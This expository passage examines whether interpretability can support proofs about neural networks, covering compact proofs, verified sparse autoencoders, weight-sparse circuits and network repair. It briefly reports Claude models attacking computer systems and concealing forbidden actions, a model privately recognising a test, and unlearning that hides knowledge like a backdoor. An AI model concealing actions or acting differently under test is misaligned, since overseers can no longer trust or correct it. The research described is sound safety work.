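Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three variables, a, b and c. It can represent them as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When only a is present, with value 1, measuring along a's direction gives 1. When b is also present with value 1, the same measurement gives 1/2, because b contributes −1/2. The contract "this measurement equals a" therefore holds only when b and c are absent. If they rarely occur together with a, the network will usually work well, but a proof has to cover the rare cases.

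### Using the mechanism to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove something about it. They chose a task with an obvious specification, in which the network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. They trained 151 small transformers on this task, each from different random starting weights, and the transformers were right on an average of 99.92% of inputs.

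The networks all work in much the same way. A single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one smaller, regardless of their positions in the list, and then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. For the input 7, 12, 40, 41, the number 41 gets about 3.4 times as much weight as 40, while 7 and 12 get almost none, so the network outputs 41.

Gross and colleagues devised 102 ways of proving a lower limit on a network's accuracy over all inputs. Three of them illustrate the tradeoff:

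| Knowledge of the network that the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None: run every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| The separate routes by which numbers affect the output | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. For the input 5, 20, 50, 30, the proof keeps the largest number, 50, and the last one, 30, which the network also uses in a separate calculation. It then checks simpler inputs such as 5, 5, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30. If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original input, because averaging makes that input a mixture of the simpler ones. So the proof only has to cover inputs with at most three different numbers, and it can compute each number's effect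 once and reuse the result.

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the brute-force proof, which runs every input. The gap widens for longer lists, because each extra number multiplies the brute-force computation by more than 64, while the second proof's computation grows only with the square of the list's length.

The third proof saves more by treating all sufficiently small numbers together and assuming the worst case for them each time. This is too pessimistic for many inputs that the network gets right, so the proved accuracy falls to 70%. Without a mathematical trick for combining the worst cases, it would fall to 35%.

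### Errors with no known pattern

Some of the shorter proofs also replace the table of attention scores with a simple pattern where the score depends only on a number's size. This pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest one in the table and seems to explain the scores almost completely, but a proof must also allow for the remainder. One such proof established an accuracy of 67.5% with a careful limit on the remainder, but only 28% with a cruder limit.

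Gross and colleagues call such remainders structureless errors and found that they add up quickly. The table of scores is the product of several smaller tables. When the researchers simplified each smaller table separately and assumed that the remainders combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof established nothing useful.

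Suppose a calculation adds 100 errors of 0.01, each either positive or negative. If the signs are random, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically around 0.1 in size, but it reaches 1 if all the signs agree. The weights are fixed, so the total has a definite value, but the direct way to find it is to do the full calculation that the proof was meant to avoid. Later layers can magnify any error the proof has to allow for.

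Most ordinary programs don't have this difficulty. A C function that never writes to a variable leaves it unchanged, so the next proof doesn't have to allow for a small change in its value.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors in a network don't build up. If they are right, AI agents could try thousands of strategies without finding a short proof. They suggest that researchers might settle for guarantees about the typical case, but these would not be strict proofs. The networks they studied had one layer and no ReLUs, whereas a large language model has dozens of layers and many more kinds of calculation in which errors can combine.

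### How closely a replacement network matches the original

For larger models, researchers often study a replacement network instead of the original neurons. Ladner and Althoff examined two kinds. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and a transcoder reproduces the calculation inside part of a layer. Both contain many units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another language model labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

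If the replacement doesn't match the original, the labels may describe a computation that the model never performs. To measure the mismatch, Ladner and Althoff feed the same input to the original part and its replacement, and subtract one output from the other. They treat the two parts and the subtraction as a single network, and use a verifier to prove that the difference stays within a limit δ for every input in a region around a sentence. They vary δ to find the smallest limit that the verifier can prove. They also search the region for inputs that produce large differences, because δ can't be smaller than the largest difference they find.

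The proven limit on the error for the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2 was below 1. An error of that size is still substantial, since rewording a sentence can change the numbers inside GPT-2 by a similar amount. The error was larger in later layers, arguably too large for the labels to mean much. Loose bounds don't explain this increase, because the search also found larger errors there.

The active features also depend heavily on how a sentence is worded. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase, dividing the number of shared features by the number of different features in the two lists together. If ten are the same, the score is 10/30, or 0.33. These are some of the scores, averaged over the layers of each model:

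| Model and replacement | One word replaced by a synonym | All content words replaced | Sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

In the worst layer of GPT-2, rephrasing reduced the sparse autoencoder's score to 0.05, so only about two of the 20 features stayed the same. This could mislead an auditor. In one example, the most active features for a request concerned cultivating a pathogen, and an auditor relying on them would have refused the request. After a small change of wording, the most active features concerned workplace culture.

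The replacement may not be entirely to blame, because a synonym can also change GPT-2's own prediction.

Retraining the replacement with the verifier's bounds tightened the proved limit by about 90%. It also cut the average number of active features at layer 6 to about 14, which makes them easier to read. But for a given sentence, the verifier could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that they would remain so throughout the region. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to GPT-2, since the retrained replacement follows it closely. A proof can't yet rely on these features the way a proof about `price` relies on the contract for `search`.

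Even a replacement network that closely matches the original may have no feature for a dangerous concept. Ladner and Althoff also cite a finding that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features. By contrast, two engineers who reverse engineered the same C program would probably agree on most of its variables.

The layers may be more promising as modules. Ladner and Althoff propose a contract for each one: if the incoming numbers lie within a certain range, the outgoing numbers lie within another range, and the replacement is accurate to within δ. The proofs for successive layers would join up if each layer's output range fitted inside the next layer's input range. So far they don't fit, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 the proof covers a range about five times too small. Widening that range would loosen the bounds, so the next layer would need a wider range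 too.

### From full explanation to monitoring

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Such a complete account has proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

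Difficulty is only one of the reasons for the change. Lindsey writes that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. Claude models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to investigate why. So the change doesn't show that networks lack usable parts, though it does suggest that the people most experienced at looking for them don't expect a full account soon enough to help with current models.

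Anthropic's researchers have audited models using a method that translates activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how one copy of a model is trained to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. More accurate reconstructions earn a higher reward. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

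The training doesn't directly reward descriptions of a layer's activity for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found, however, that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked the audit findings by other methods. The descriptions are useful evidence for an auditor, but they don't help with a proof, because they set no limit on what the next layer will do.

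### Networks trained to have readable parts

Developers can train a network to have parts instead of looking for them in a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron had so few connections that the model could not easily spread one concept over many neurons.

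Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could perform it. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections and resembles a small function with two named variables. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second's to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching mark.

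Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text, so a higher average indicates a more deeply nested list. But the average also depends on the length of the text. Two opening brackets among 40 symbols give 0.05, while one among ten gives 0.1, so a long nested list can have a lower average than a short flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted from this flaw that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. They found the bug by understanding the circuit, much as a programmer might find one by reading source code.

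These results are the best evidence that a network can have parts like those of a program, but they are not proofs. Gao and colleagues checked a circuit by freezing everything outside it at its average value and confirming that the model could still do the task. A proof would have to hold even for the worst values, as in the work on finding the largest number. The team interpreted only three circuits by hand, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

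The July 2026 paper *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reduces the need to choose a task first. It uses a language model to propose an explanation for each weight, which is close to what Olah hoped for.

The main limitation is scale. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge. GPT-OSS 120B has thousands of times as many parameters. Sparse models also need much more computation to train than equally capable ordinary ones, and Gao's team thinks they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

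The drawbacks of sparsity may shrink. Larger sparse models were both more capable and more readable than smaller ones with the same number of nonzero weights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which limits how many neurons are active at once instead of how many weights are nonzero, found that making the layers moderately wider can compensate for extreme sparsity. But training a new, readable model replaces the old one. Gao's team also tried connecting a sparse model to an existing ordinary one and using it as a readable replacement. The results are preliminary, and the approach again depends on how well the replacement matches the original.

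### Whether ordinary neurons are already readable

Some researchers now think trained networks already have these parts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition, including some he helped publish. A well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

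In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in a language model, even by its most generous measure. His preliminary estimate for a recent model, Qwen3-32B, is that about 90% of neurons have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons have short descriptions and that people can predict when the neurons will be active.

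*Media Monitor* also reports that other researchers are sceptical. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

Cammarata may well be right that neurons are easier to read than most people thought, which would greatly help auditors. But a proof has to account for more than a neuron's main job. One neuron he describes responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. "The *Titanic* neuron" is a good name for most purposes, but a contract would also have to set limits on the weak responses. Across millions of neurons, those responses could be the same kind of remainder that ruined the shorter proofs about four-number lists.

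### Repairing one fault

Engineers can repair the overflow in the binary search by changing the line that computes `mid`. They then have to prove again that `search` meets its contract. The contract itself is the same, so the proofs about `price` and every other function that calls `search` still hold.

Even a tiny network is harder to repair in this way. Take the network from earlier with the output y = h₁ − h₂, where h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). The verifier proved that y is never negative. Suppose the developers find that when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.5, the network outputs 1 but should output 0.8. They can correct this by changing one weight:

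y = h₁ − 1.4 · h₂

The output for that input is now 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8, as required. But when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the output has changed from 0 to −0.4, and the proved property no longer holds. The new weight affects the half of the inputs for which x₁ is greater than x₂. In a C program, a programmer could have added a condition that applied only to the faulty case.

A repair might stay more local in a sparse network. But even there, the four main components of the circuit for quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only nine. Changing one of these components could affect whatever the other 32 connections are used for.

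Retraining a large language model can also fail to remove the fault, whereas deleting a function from a C program does remove the function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity, comparing each neuron before and after the training. They found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Some seem to work like a backdoor, in which certain inputs trigger different behaviour. A model that hides the knowledge does worse on a test of it but still contains it, so someone might be able to recover it.

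Shone and Dunlap also studied "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations. They could use neurons to find what this training had changed, which may eventually help developers make more precise repairs.

A proof about a network applies only to the exact weights that the verifier examined, so it doesn't cover a retrained version. This hardly matters for networks as small as those in ACAS Xu, because the developers can rerun the verifier within minutes. For a larger network, they might prove that the new version's output stays close to the old one's everywhere except near the fault. If the old proof showed that a steering angle stays below 28 degrees when the limit is 30, and the new angle differs by at most one degree, the limit still holds. This works only if the old proof left a margin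 and the verifier can handle both versions at once.

Contracts between layers would make repairing a network more like repairing C code. Developers could retrain one layer and re-prove only its contract, as long as its outputs stayed within the range that the next layer's proof covers. Ladner and Althoff include retraining individual layers in their plan for joining the proofs, but the ranges don't yet fit even for GPT-2.
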